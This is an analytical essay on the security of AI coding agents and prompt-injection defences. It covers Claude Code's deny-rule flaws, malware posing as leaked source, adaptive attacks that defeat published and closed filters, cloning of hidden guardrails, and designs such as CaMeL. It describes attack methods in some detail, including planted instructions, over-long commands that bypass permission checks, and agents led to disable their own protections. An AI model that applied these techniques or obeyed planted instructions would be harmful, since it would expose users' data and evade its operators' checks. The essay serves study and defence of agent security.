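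It is hard to say when Anthropic fixed the flaw. On 4 April Adversa added a note that the company had "seemingly" done so in version 2.1.90, and quoted a phrase from the release notes about deny rules weakening when parsing fails. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates that version to 1 April, the day before Adversa published, and the phrase comes from an item about PowerShell, not Bash. No entry up to 18 April describes a change to the Bash cap. Anthropic may well have fixed the flaw without listing the fix, but a customer who relied on deny rules could not have confirmed this from the notes.

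### Flaws found while the source was closed

Researchers had found ways around Claude Code's permission rules before the leak made those rules easier to read. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, describes a flaw involving symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. If a user had denied Claude Code access to a file, it could still read that file through a link. An outside researcher reported the flaw, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.7, which users with automatic updates received automatically. The public advisory followed on 6 February 2026, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

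That is coordinated disclosure working as intended on a closed program. Adversa seems to have handled its disclosure differently. It published the flaw's location with advice on what to do "until Anthropic deploys a fix", and does not mention telling the company first. Tens of thousands of copies were in circulation, so Adversa may have thought others would find the flaw within days anyway.

The table lists these two flaws with other permission problems that Anthropic fixed around the same time. The entry for version 2.1.74 comes from an Anthropic release note. The last entry comes from *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026), the Japanese technology company Classmethod's summary of a later release.

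| Date or version | What went wrong | Relative to the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory of 6 February (fixed in 2.1.7) | Deny rules missed files reached through symbolic links | Before |
| 2.1.74 | A user's allow rules could override ask rules set by their organisation | Before |
| 25 March (2.1.83) | A start-up option bypassed the organisation's policy on outside tool servers | Before |
| Adversa's report of 2 April | Very long commands skipped the deny rules | After |
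| 9 April (2.1.98) | Some combined commands turned a deny rule into a question | After |
| 17 April (2.1.113) | Deny rules missed commands started through certain other commands | After |
| August (2.1.246) | Some malformed commands did not always require approval | After |

Anthropic doesn't say in its notes who found most of these flaws, so the April fixes may or may not have come from people reading the leaked source. In most of the flaws, a rule covered the obvious form of an action but missed another form. Classmethod (2026) lists many further permission fixes in a July release, more than three months after the leak, which suggests the problem is hard whether or not anyone is reading the code.

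### Open and closed harnesses

If openness improved security by itself, agents with open-source harnesses should have a better record than closed ones. The closest thing to a comparison is *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, in which Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) describe authorised attacks they carried out in 2025 on two proprietary agent products. They wanted to know whether stricter coding standards and formal reviews had spared these products the weaknesses that researchers kept finding in open-source agents.

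The first product was an assistant that diagnosed and repaired bugs reported on GitHub. Its developers had restricted it to a list of approved commands, but some of those commands could start others that were not on the list. They also treated a user invoking the assistant as consent to whatever it did next. The IBM team showed that a stranger who could only file a bug report could hide instructions in it, get the assistant to act on them, and eventually run code on the company's servers. The second product let customers build their own agents, and ran customers' code in containers with weak isolation and unrestricted internet access. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that both products had much the same weaknesses as open-source agents.

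The team had the first product's source code, which they say sped up the work but wasn't required, since a determined attacker could have inferred similar information from the outside. The assistant made that easier by posting detailed feedback even after an attack failed, and attackers could practice in their own repositories. Swire thought a secret would become less effective as attackers made easy, repeated attempts like these.

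Eykholt and colleagues reviewed the February 2026 source code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can also write and run code. They found several layers of defence, mostly lists of permitted people, tools and files. The rules applied at so many levels that users could easily misconfigure them. By default, the main session ran outside any sandbox with the same privileges as its owner, so an injection could in theory lead the agent to switch off its own protections. This weakness existed even though anyone could read the code. OpenClaw's developers had also reported formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) of several components, but outsiders could not check this because the repository with the details had been taken offline.

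The IBM team studied only two proprietary products and one open one, and did not choose them at random. Proprietary agents also often borrow from open-source ones or begin as copies of them, so the two groups aren't really separate. Still, the study doesn't support the idea that closed development produced safer harnesses.

The number of security advisories for an agent depends on how many people are looking for flaws as well as on how many flaws there are, so it is not a reliable way to compare open and closed agents. Suppose a closed agent has 60 flaws and outsiders find one in twenty, while an open agent has 30 and outsiders find one in three. The closed agent will have three advisories and the open one ten, although the open one started with half as many flaws. Once both vendors have fixed these, 57 flaws remain in the closed agent and 20 in the open one. Eykholt and colleagues note that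 researchers have studied proprietary agents much less than open ones, so real advisory counts probably also understate the flaws in closed agents relative to open ones.

Vendors also report flaws differently. One may issue an advisory for every flaw, while another mentions a fix in one line of its release notes, among dozens of cosmetic changes. A popular product with a bounty programme also attracts more reports than an obscure one. How long serious flaws went unrepaired would be more useful to someone choosing an agent than how many were reported, but Adversa's case shows that even this can be hard to establish.

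### Malicious copies

Neither Adversa nor SecurityWeek reports that anyone used the deny-rule flaw in a real attack. As with TETRA, the lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because Adversa says the program left no log entry when it skipped the rules. A victim might discover that their credentials were stolen without learning how.

Criminals did exploit the leak by using it as bait for malware. Zscaler found a GitHub repository that claimed to offer the leaked source with the paid features unlocked. Its download installed Vidar, which steals passwords and other data, and GhostSocks, which routes other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer. Jacob Santos' *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* reports at least 533 downloads of the latest version of the malicious file. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware*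 (2026) reports that the link to it has since been removed.

These attackers had no need of Anthropic's code. Trend Micro, another security company, points out that they were exploiting the publicity, and that the same kind of campaign had used other fake AI tools as bait earlier in the year. The lure worked because people wanted something they could not get from an official source. If Anthropic had released the code deliberately, curious developers would have had a safe place to download it, so it would be wrong to count these infections as a cost of open publication. (Malware in axios, a package that Claude Code depends on, appeared on npm within hours of the leak, but it had nothing to do with it.)

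### What the secrecy had bought

Anthropic had never kept the code fully secret, since anyone could download the minified program. One commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that whoever wanted the code already had it. Nolan reports that an early version had exposed its original source in a similar way in February 2025. VentureBeat accepts that the text of the prompts had always been easy to extract, but argues that the readable source removed the effort of research. It restored the names, the structure and the engineers' comments, some of which warned about previously exploitable weaknesses.

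Secrecy therefore most delayed the people with the least time and skill. A well-funded attacker could have assigned someone to work through the minified program, while a casual attacker or a researcher with a free weekend would probably have given up. The people kept out this way include many of the volunteers who might have reported the deny-rule flaw, but not most of the attackers who could do serious damage. The delay is also getting shorter as AI agents get better at reading code, and Adversa had already used an agent for part of that work.

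The leak made some attacks easier to plan. VentureBeat describes an analysis by Jun Zhou of the security company Straiker, who studied how Claude Code summarises long conversations to save space. He argued that an instruction planted in a project file could survive the summary and reappear as though the user had given it. He also noted that the program used three parsers that sometimes interpreted the same command differently, and that an attacker could look for such commands. Zhou worked this out from the source code, and VentureBeat doesn't report anyone carrying out either attack. An attacker without the source would have had to find both behaviours by trial and error.

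However, Anthropic could repair its program quickly. It released 18 further versions between 1 and 18 April, and many users receive updates automatically. The leaked version was out of date within a day, although much of its design will have carried over. TETRA's radios were much slower to repair, so a long period without outside review left their users far worse off. When a maker can replace its software overnight, most of the harm from an undiscovered flaw happens before somebody reports it. Nobody has published how long the cap on checks had been in place, which one would need to know to work out how much harm the secrecy did.

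Even with that figure, a single leak would be a poor experiment. Enormous publicity drew in researchers who might never have looked at a quiet open-source release. The leak also involved one of the most popular coding agents, at a time when AI tools could help people read its half a million lines of code. The record contains only the flaws that someone chose to report, so it would miss any others that an attacker found in the source and kept quiet about.

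Some of what Anthropic lost had little to do with its users' security. The source contained 44 switches for unreleased features, which VentureBeat expected to help competitors develop comparable ones sooner. It also contained measures against distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's outputs. According to VentureBeat, one of them inserted fake tools as decoys, and the leak made workarounds easy to document. Decoys only work on people who don't know about them, so this measure depended on secrecy. That secrecy protected Anthropic's business but did not benefit the developers who relied on the deny rules.

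## Prompt-injection filters, published and hidden

Anthropic could fix the flaw in Claude Code's deny rules once somebody noticed it. A prompt-injection filter's blind spots are harder to fix, so publishing a filter seems riskier than publishing a harness. Companies have published some filters and kept others secret. Researchers have attacked both kinds, and their results give a rough idea of how much secrecy helps.

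### LlamaFirewall

In April 2025 Meta released LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source filters that it also uses in production. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe three components. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that checks users' messages and outside text for explicit attempts to override the model's instructions. AlignmentCheck gives the agent's reasoning and planned actions to a larger language model, which judges whether the agent is still doing what the user asked. CodeShield scans the code an agent writes for insecure patterns. In the email assistant, PromptGuard 2 would screen each incoming message, and AlignmentCheck could still stop the attack if the assistant began forwarding tax documents when its owner had only asked for a summary.

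Meta tested the first two components on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 realistic agent tasks with planted attacks. Without a filter, 17.6% of attacks succeeded. PromptGuard reduced that to 7.5%, AlignmentCheck to 2.9%, and the two together to 1.75%. The combination also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed from 47.7% to 42.7%, a relative drop of about a tenth.

Meta got these results by running the filters over recorded sessions that all used the same attack template, so the attacker could not respond to being blocked. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark covers a narrow class of attacks and that PromptGuard may not be enough on its own against more varied ones.

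Meta's reasons for releasing the filters are mostly about adoption and shared maintenance. Its team compares LlamaFirewall to Snort, YARA and Sigma, established security tools for which outsiders contribute detection rules. A developer can add a scanner to LlamaFirewall by writing a search pattern or a prompt, whereas proprietary safety systems are hard to inspect or customise. Meta also needed filters with public weights for one of its own experiments. To compare PromptGuard 2 fairly with its competitors, the team had to adjust every filter's threshold until each reduced the agent's usefulness by the same 3%.

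Anyone choosing a filter needs comparative tests, because a single published figure can mislead. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reported that the first version of PromptGuard caught 97.5% of jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's restrictions) while wrongly flagging 3.9% of harmless prompts. Meta later retested the filter on different English prompts, with a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless ones. In that test, the first version caught 21.2% of jailbreaks and PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5%. Part of the improvement came from training on attacks that Meta's testers had found against earlier versions. A company could train a closed filter in the same way.

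An outside test of LlamaFirewall was less encouraging. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) measured the success rates of seven kinds of attack on coding agents with and without it. Six of the rates fell when it was used, but only one fell by more than five percentage points. The strongest attack succeeded 72.47% of the time with or without it.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; later published at USENIX Security) is the best-known test of whether such defences withstand adaptive attacks. The team, many of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences, including PromptGuard. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against jailbreaks, and the others protect against prompt injection.

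| Type | Defences | How they work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Add markers or wording that keep the model to its task | 95% or more |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the rest |
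| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every trial |

The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers, for example, had reported 2% on AgentDojo, where Nasr and colleagues reached 96%.

The difference comes from how hard the attacker tried. Nasr and colleagues' automated attackers proposed a text, observed the defended system's response, and revised the text, in some tests up to 800 times per scenario. The team also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and its more than 500 participants collectively beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in each.

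The competition also shows why raw success rates need careful interpretation. For five of the six models in the PromptGuard challenge, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter on than without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants varied greatly in skill and did not all attempt the same challenges, so the two rates partly reflect who made the submissions.

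*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar result earlier that year. Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models, and their adaptive attacks beat every defence more than half the time. The original, non-adaptive attacks had succeeded against the undefended agents 56% and 9% of the time, so an adaptive attack on a defended agent could do better than an ordinary attack on an undefended one. But Zhan and colleagues gave their attackers complete access to the agents and defences, including the weights, so the results show what can happen when everything is public. They also tested each defence separately, and a combination might have done better.

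### Results from 2026

Newer defences have not removed the problem. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents on local copies of pages with misleading pop-ups. The attackers knew each defence's mechanism, prompts and decision rules but not its weights, and had up to ten rounds to revise a pop-up. They succeeded in about 92% of cases on average, across ten defence configurations for one type of agent and eleven for another. An attack counted as successful only if the final harmful action happened before the defence raised an alarm, so an operator could not have stopped it by responding to the alarm.

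Some developers now run their own adaptive tests before publishing. *CodeSentinel* (2026), which describes a filter for text in code, reports that the filter's F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.74 in one such test. F1 combines the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The loss is modest, but the filter's designers also designed the attack. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers try to break their own defences, since they often know best where the weaknesses are, and also make it easy for others to try.

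*SecPO* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a published defence. Training the agent's model to resist injections reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks about tenfold. For the attacks that still succeeded, the median number of queries rose from 53 to 96, and the median cost from $2.56 to $13.20. An attacker can easily afford $13.20, so the lower success rate is the more important gain. The remaining failures could also be hard to notice, because in 75 of 140 successful attacks on one benchmark, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's.

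The strongest result came from a very simple filter. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker to test nine defence configurations that were supposed to stop a model revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a check in ordinary application code, which inspected each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks were independent random attempts, the true failure rate would be below about 1 in 5,000, with 95% confidence. An attacker who learns from failures doesn't make independent attempts, so the real assurance is weaker. The check's task was also easier than that of most filters, because an operator can specify a password in advance but not every harmful email.

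Anthropic relies on auto mode, which it made the default in Claude Code, to protect users from prompt injection. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports an attack found by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims it works 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode prevented the agent from stopping the harmful code. The 80% figure is one researcher's claim about one attack, so it isn't comparable with the benchmark averages.

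### What attackers gain from the design

Nearly all of these defences were public, so publication could have contributed to their high failure rates. Nasr and colleagues tested this by attacking one defence, MELON, with and without knowledge of its design.

MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent takes the same actions both times, MELON attributes them to planted text and raises an alarm. The attacker is not supposed to know the second request in advance. Against an agent using the Llama 3.3 70B model, an automated attacker with no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. With full access to the paper and the code, it succeeded 95% of the time.

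The same attacker succeeded in every scenario when the agent had no defence. Out of 100 scenarios, MELON would therefore protect 24 if it were secret and only five if it were public. Most of its protection on this model depended on attackers not knowing about it. This is the best evidence in these studies that publication can weaken a defence. However, MELON was unusually dependent on surprise, and attackers still beat it about three times out of four when it was effectively secret.

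Zhan and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. One defence they tested rewrites outside text before the agent reads it, which disrupts wording that an attacker has optimised. On one agent, attacks optimised without regard to this defence succeeded 8% of the time, while attacks tailored to it succeeded 54% of the time. On the other agent, the rates were 53% and 79%. The tailored attacks used the weights as well as the design, so these differences reflect the value of complete access, which a paper alone would not give.

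Attackers no longer need much skill to use published code. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, researchers gave AI coding assistants, such as Claude Code, the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence, DRIFT. The assistants found hidden prompts and assumptions in the code and wrote attacks tailored to them, which raised success rates "by up to 50–60%". The abstract gives the increase in per cent, so an attack that had worked 40% of the time would work at most 60 to 64% of the time. If the researchers meant percentage points, the same attack would work at most 90 to 100% of the time. Either way, this is the largest increase, not the typical one. Developers whose defences depend on hidden prompts can no longer assume that only an expert will read the code closely.

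Knowing a defence's design is less useful to attackers who haven't practised against it. *RATION* (2026), which describes an access-control system for agents, tested an attack written once with the defence in mind. That attack succeeded less often than attacks from a public benchmark, whose developers had never seen RATION but had refined their attacks repeatedly against a different agent. A person who reads about a defence still has to find wording that works, usually by trial and error. Publishing a filter's weights, which lets attackers practise privately, therefore probably helps them more than describing its architecture.

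### Attacks on hidden filters

If secrecy protected filters well, closed filters should survive attacks that defeat open ones. Google's Model Armor was the only proprietary defence among the twelve. The table compares it with the three open filters, with all four protecting an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median covers only scenarios where the attacker eventually succeeded.

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Tasks completed |
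|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard (open) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI (open) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard (open) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor (closed) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

Against the adaptive attacker, Google's closed filter, Model Armor, did slightly better than PromptGuard, the same as Protect AI and worse than PIGuard. PIGuard appears to have been stricter, as the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without a filter. Google's secrecy didn't make Model Armor unusually strong or weak, and the attacker needed about as many queries to get past it as to get past PromptGuard. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent's model, attacks succeeded 75% of the time against PromptGuard, 56% against Model Armor and 49% against PIGuard, so the closed filter did noticeably better than one open filter but worse than another.

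The comparison includes only one closed product, and the attacker saw each filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. It therefore tests whether hiding a filter's weights and design helps, but not whether hiding its scores does. Results also vary considerably between fixed tests. PromptGuard more than halved the success rate of this attack template in Meta's evaluation, but barely reduced it here.

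An attacker might also develop an attack on an open filter and then use it against a closed one. Zhang and colleagues found that pop-ups optimised against one agent could deceive others without further queries. Similarly, attacks refined on another agent still worked against RATION. However, Zhan and colleagues found that most attacks worked best against the defence they were designed for, by a large margin for the stronger defences. These experiments concern transfer between agents or between open defences, so they don't directly measure how often attacks transfer from an open filter to a closed one. Some transfer seems likely, because the three open filters in the table use the same kind of classifier, trained on similar mixtures of harmless text and known attacks. A company that builds a closed filter in the same way may well give it some of the same weaknesses.

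An attacker can also build a copy of the hidden filter. Yao, Xia and colleagues did this for the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025). They sent queries to each product, trained a small open model to imitate its judgements, and concentrated further queries on cases where the two disagreed. The copies matched the products' rules at a rate above 0.92, for less than $85 in query charges. Attackers can then practise on the copy in private, almost as if the company had published the original.

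This overstates the attackers' position a little. Yao and colleagues asked each product to score candidate responses, so the copy probably learned the judgement of the whole product, including the main model, and not just a separate filter's. A copy that agrees with the original on typical cases may also disagree on the unusual ones that attackers look for. Still, $85 is very little to pay for a copy to practise on, and a company that spends a great deal to keep its filter's general rules secret should expect someone to work out most of them.

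### Whether publication caused the failures

The MELON result somewhat supports the view that publication caused the failures, as does the greater success of tailored attacks over general ones. If every developer had kept their defence secret, some attackers would have taken longer and others would have given up.

But the evidence that determined attackers would have succeeded anyway is stronger. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition did not know that a defence might be present, and they still beat every challenge. Model Armor failed about as often as comparable open filters. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safety settings, and all three revealed every secret they held. Gemini and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds, though their makers don't publish the models' weights.

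A better explanation of the failures is that the attackers could see the results of their attempts. Competitors watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as they happened. The automated attackers read the system's responses and, when attacking filters, the filters' confidence scores. A stranger who emails somebody else's assistant usually sees none of this. None of the experiments put attackers in that position, so the results may underestimate the value of secrecy for an assistant that only its owner can query. The results are much more relevant to products on which anyone can open an account.

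Publication also affected what defenders knew. Before the adaptive tests, a company choosing a defence would have seen a list of attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding their findings would have been more dangerous than publishing them, because developers would have kept relying on defences that only appeared robust. Zhan and colleagues also published their methods in full because, they said, the methods were adapted from existing work and any capable team could eventually find them. Both groups were defending their own decisions, but it's hard to see how customers would have learned that the original figures were too optimistic if nobody could test the defences or report the results.

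It remains uncertain how many attacks go unreported. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that closed products limit what researchers can see of their defences, and that skilled attackers may never disclose their successes. It is therefore hard to tell whether a closed filter with few known failures is secure or has failures that nobody has reported. The same problem applies to a closed agent with few advisories.

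### Where secrecy still gains time

Scores are the easiest part of a filter to hide. Nasr and colleagues explain that an automated attacker that receives only a success or failure result for each attempt cannot measure its progress, so its search is close to random guessing. They got around this by giving their attacker the agent's text responses and a second model's rating of each attempt. An operator can withhold some of that information by returning refusals without a score or explanation and by hiding the agent's reasoning. This inconveniences honest developers who want to know why the filter blocked a harmless message, but the operator can tell them through a support channel.

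A limit on attempts can also help, because even successful attackers usually need several. Suppose an attack takes *n* attempts, and an attacker with *m* accounts can make *r* attempts a day on each. The attack then takes about

*T* = *n* / (*mr*)

days. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the median successful attack on PromptGuard with GPT-5 Mini took 45 queries. If the operator allows five suspicious messages a day before locking an account, an attacker with one account needs nine days. An attacker with ten accounts needs less than one. The limit therefore depends on how hard it is to open accounts, and it does nothing against someone who practises on a public copy of the filter. Zhang and colleagues' attackers needed at most ten rounds, so a limit would have to be very strict to stop them.

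Changing the rules regularly adds to this delay. If the operator changes the rules every *R* days and each change makes old attacks useless, an attacker can use an attack for only *R* − *T* days before starting again, or not at all if *T* is longer than *R*. With the single account above, monthly changes would leave the attacker 21 usable days out of 30, and weekly changes would leave none. With ten accounts, weekly changes would still leave about six days out of seven.

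The calculation assumes that each change defeats the old attacks, but a new threshold or retraining on similar data will leave many of a filter's blind spots in place. If each saved attack independently has an even chance of surviving a change, an attacker with three of them has a 7 in 8 chance that at least one still works. Rotation works best when the new rule detects something different, such as an unusual sequence of actions instead of suspicious wording.

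Secret keys do not solve this problem if attackers can get in without knowing them. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret code while reading the incoming text, and treats the text as safe if the model succeeds. The code resembles a key in Kerckhoffs's sense because the operator can change it at any time. However, Nasr and colleagues found texts that redirected the agent and still passed the check without containing the code.

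Rules that alert an operator without visibly blocking anything are better candidates for secrecy, like Swire's hidden cameras. The operator may notice dozens of failed attempts on an account and close the account before an attempt succeeds. Yao and colleagues assume that a company may audit queries this way and refuse service to suspicious customers.

A company can add these private measures to a public filter. LlamaFirewall lets a company combine its own scanners with Meta's, so the company could keep its rules and thresholds secret while using a classifier that outsiders have tested. A small company gets a filter it probably couldn't have trained, and Nasr and colleagues think such filters are still worth having because they block some unsophisticated attacks. The filter doesn't justify giving the company's assistant more privileges, though, since a persistent attacker will probably get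 past it.

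## CaMeL and the published design patterns

A filter fails when an attacker finds wording that gets past it. Some researchers assume that attackers will find such wording, so they design agents in which a model that follows an attacker's instructions can do little harm. The best-known design is Google DeepMind's CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL should work as well against attackers who have read the paper, so publishing it carried little risk, but getting people to use it has been difficult.

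### How CaMeL handles one request

CaMeL builds on the dual-model pattern, which Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The pattern pairs a planner that has tools with a quarantined reader that has none. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, repeats an example from the CaMeL paper that exposes a flaw in his pattern. An assistant's owner asks it to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Suppose a stranger from another company wrote those notes.

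The planning model cannot look for Bob's address itself, so it asks the quarantined model to find it. If the stranger has hidden an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may return the stranger's address instead of Bob's, and the assistant will send the document there. The stranger has then changed a value that the plan uses without adding a step to the plan.

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds checks on the values. The planning model receives only the owner's words and descriptions of the tools. It then writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language. Simplified, the program for this request would be:

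```
notes = find_file("notes from last meeting")
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter made of ordinary software runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. It stores each result under the name the program gives it, and the planning model never sees the contents. The quarantined model sees the notes but can only return an answer. The program can require that answer to be formatted as an email address, which rules out a paragraph of instructions but not the stranger's address.

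The interpreter also attaches labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes an extension of CaMeL, explains that these labels record where a value came from and who may read it. The program got the address from the notes, so the address's label records the notes as its source. The interpreter sets the labels itself, so a deceived model can't remove them.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call based on its details and the labels on its inputs. The policy for sending email might allow recipients whom the owner already trusts and ask the owner about anyone else. It would then ask the owner before the document went to the stranger's address.

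The labels also help if the notes give Bob's real address but the wrong document. Suppose the hidden instruction makes the quarantined model return the name of the payroll file. The label on that file lists who may read it, and if Bob isn't on the list, a policy that compares recipients with permitted readers will block the file from being sent. If Bob is on the list, he gets the wrong file, but nothing leaks because he was already allowed to read it.

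### What the guarantee covers and leaves out

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the central guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means the agent can only follow a plan that the user's instruction and other trusted information determined in advance. Outside data may decide which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but can't add a new one. The policies add a guarantee about where data may go, which is only as good as the rules someone has written.

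Neither guarantee depends on the attacker's ignorance. An attacker who knows the interpreter's source code, and even the program for this request, can still only influence values that are labeled with their origin. By contrast, MELON lost most of its protection once attackers could read its design. Reading CaMeL's code could help an attacker find a bug in the interpreter, and reading a company's policies would reveal which recipients it trusts. The company can keep its policies private without relying on that secrecy.

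CaMeL does not ensure that the quarantined model's output is accurate. If the owner asks for a summary of a stranger's contract, an injection can make the model leave out an unfavourable clause, and the labels will show only that the summary came from the contract. CaMeL also treats everything in the owner's request as trusted, including any text the owner has copied from a web page. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt, manipulated output and side channels as the three main gaps.

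A side channel reveals information indirectly. For example, a program might send one harmless message if the private notes mention a merger and another if they don't. Neither message contains text from the notes, but the recipient can work out whether they mention a merger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* uses a formal model to show that labels cannot protect every plan if they follow data but not the choices a program makes based on it. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values affected by those choices, which should close this channel.

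According to Willison, the CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the policies. He adds that he still has trouble thinking through such rules after two decades of working on application security.

### AgentDojo, and what CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Meta used for its filters. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Its 97 user tasks need up to 18 tool calls each. The researchers also wrote goals for attackers, such as sending a security code to an outside address, and planted them in data the agent will retrieve. They paired every task with every goal in the same setting, which produced 629 security cases. A later version has more goals for the office suite and 949 cases, so studies give different totals.

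Ordinary code checks the simulated inbox or bank account at the end to determine whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because an injection might deceive it too.

In the second version of the CaMeL paper, from June 2025, agents completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) also cites these figures. The loss can be much larger with other models. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared defences on GPT-4o, where an undefended agent completed 83% of the tasks. For CaMeL, the researchers used its published score of 54% because they could not fully reproduce its results.

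These figures are for tasks without an attack. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison, the undefended agent's completion rate fell from 83% to 50% when attackers were present, while CaMeL's stayed at about 54%. An agent that regularly encounters injections might therefore complete at least as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, though most agents probably encounter them rarely.

CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, so a task that normally costs 10 cents would cost about 28 cents.

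Better models reduce the loss of usefulness but don't remove it. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, where teams of agents carry out professional tasks in several steps. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and adapt, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code for data it has never seen, so the researchers first had to document the format of every tool's output.

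AgentDojo is more useful for measuring these drawbacks than for comparing security. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also stopped every attack with a simple filter, a second model that rewrites tool outputs to remove suspicious instructions, and the agent still completed 74% of the tasks. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks are too weak and that some of its measurements are faulty. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests on a multi-agent version, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without added defences. CaMeL's design gives a reason to expect its score of zero successful attacks, but the only evidence for a filter with the same score is the test itself, and many filters with scores near zero have failed against adaptive attackers.

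### Six patterns and what they give up

CaMeL is an elaborate version of an idea that developers can also apply more simply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, all based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Each pattern enforces the rule by limiting what the agent can do.

| Pattern | What the agent may not do | What usefulness it loses |
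|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Take actions outside a fixed list, or read their results | It can't handle requests the developer didn't foresee |
| Plan-then-execute | Change its list of actions after reading outside data | It struggles when one result should determine the next step |
| Map-reduce | Let one document affect how it reads another, or pass on free text from any of them | It can't easily compare documents or combine their contents |
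| Dual model | Show untrusted text to the model that holds the tools | The planner can't use its own judgement on the text |
| Code-then-execute | Depart from a program written in advance | It can't look at a result and decide to try something else |
| Context minimisation | Keep the user's original wording when it writes the answer | It may lose details that would have improved the answer |

CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute. The action selector is at the other extreme, since its model only translates a request into one of several prepared commands. A shop's chatbot built this way might only be able to find a customer's last order and link to the password settings. Context minimisation is for cases where the user may be the attacker. A customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote could add an instruction to offer a huge discount. To guard against this, the chatbot turns the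 request into a database search, deletes the customer's wording, and writes its reply from the search results.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare several patterns on an assistant that organises a person's files. An action selector is immune to anything written in the files, but it loses most of the ability to search by meaning, which was the reason for using a language model. Plan-then-execute keeps more of that ability, but if the plan is to find and move files, instructions hidden in a file could still make the assistant find confidential ones and move them to a public network drive.

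Map-reduce works better for this assistant. A separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no to a question such as "Is this file about tax?" Ordinary code, or another model that sees only the answers, then moves the files. A malicious file can cause itself to be misfiled but can't affect the others. With only yes-or-no answers, the same assistant couldn't explain how two contracts differ.

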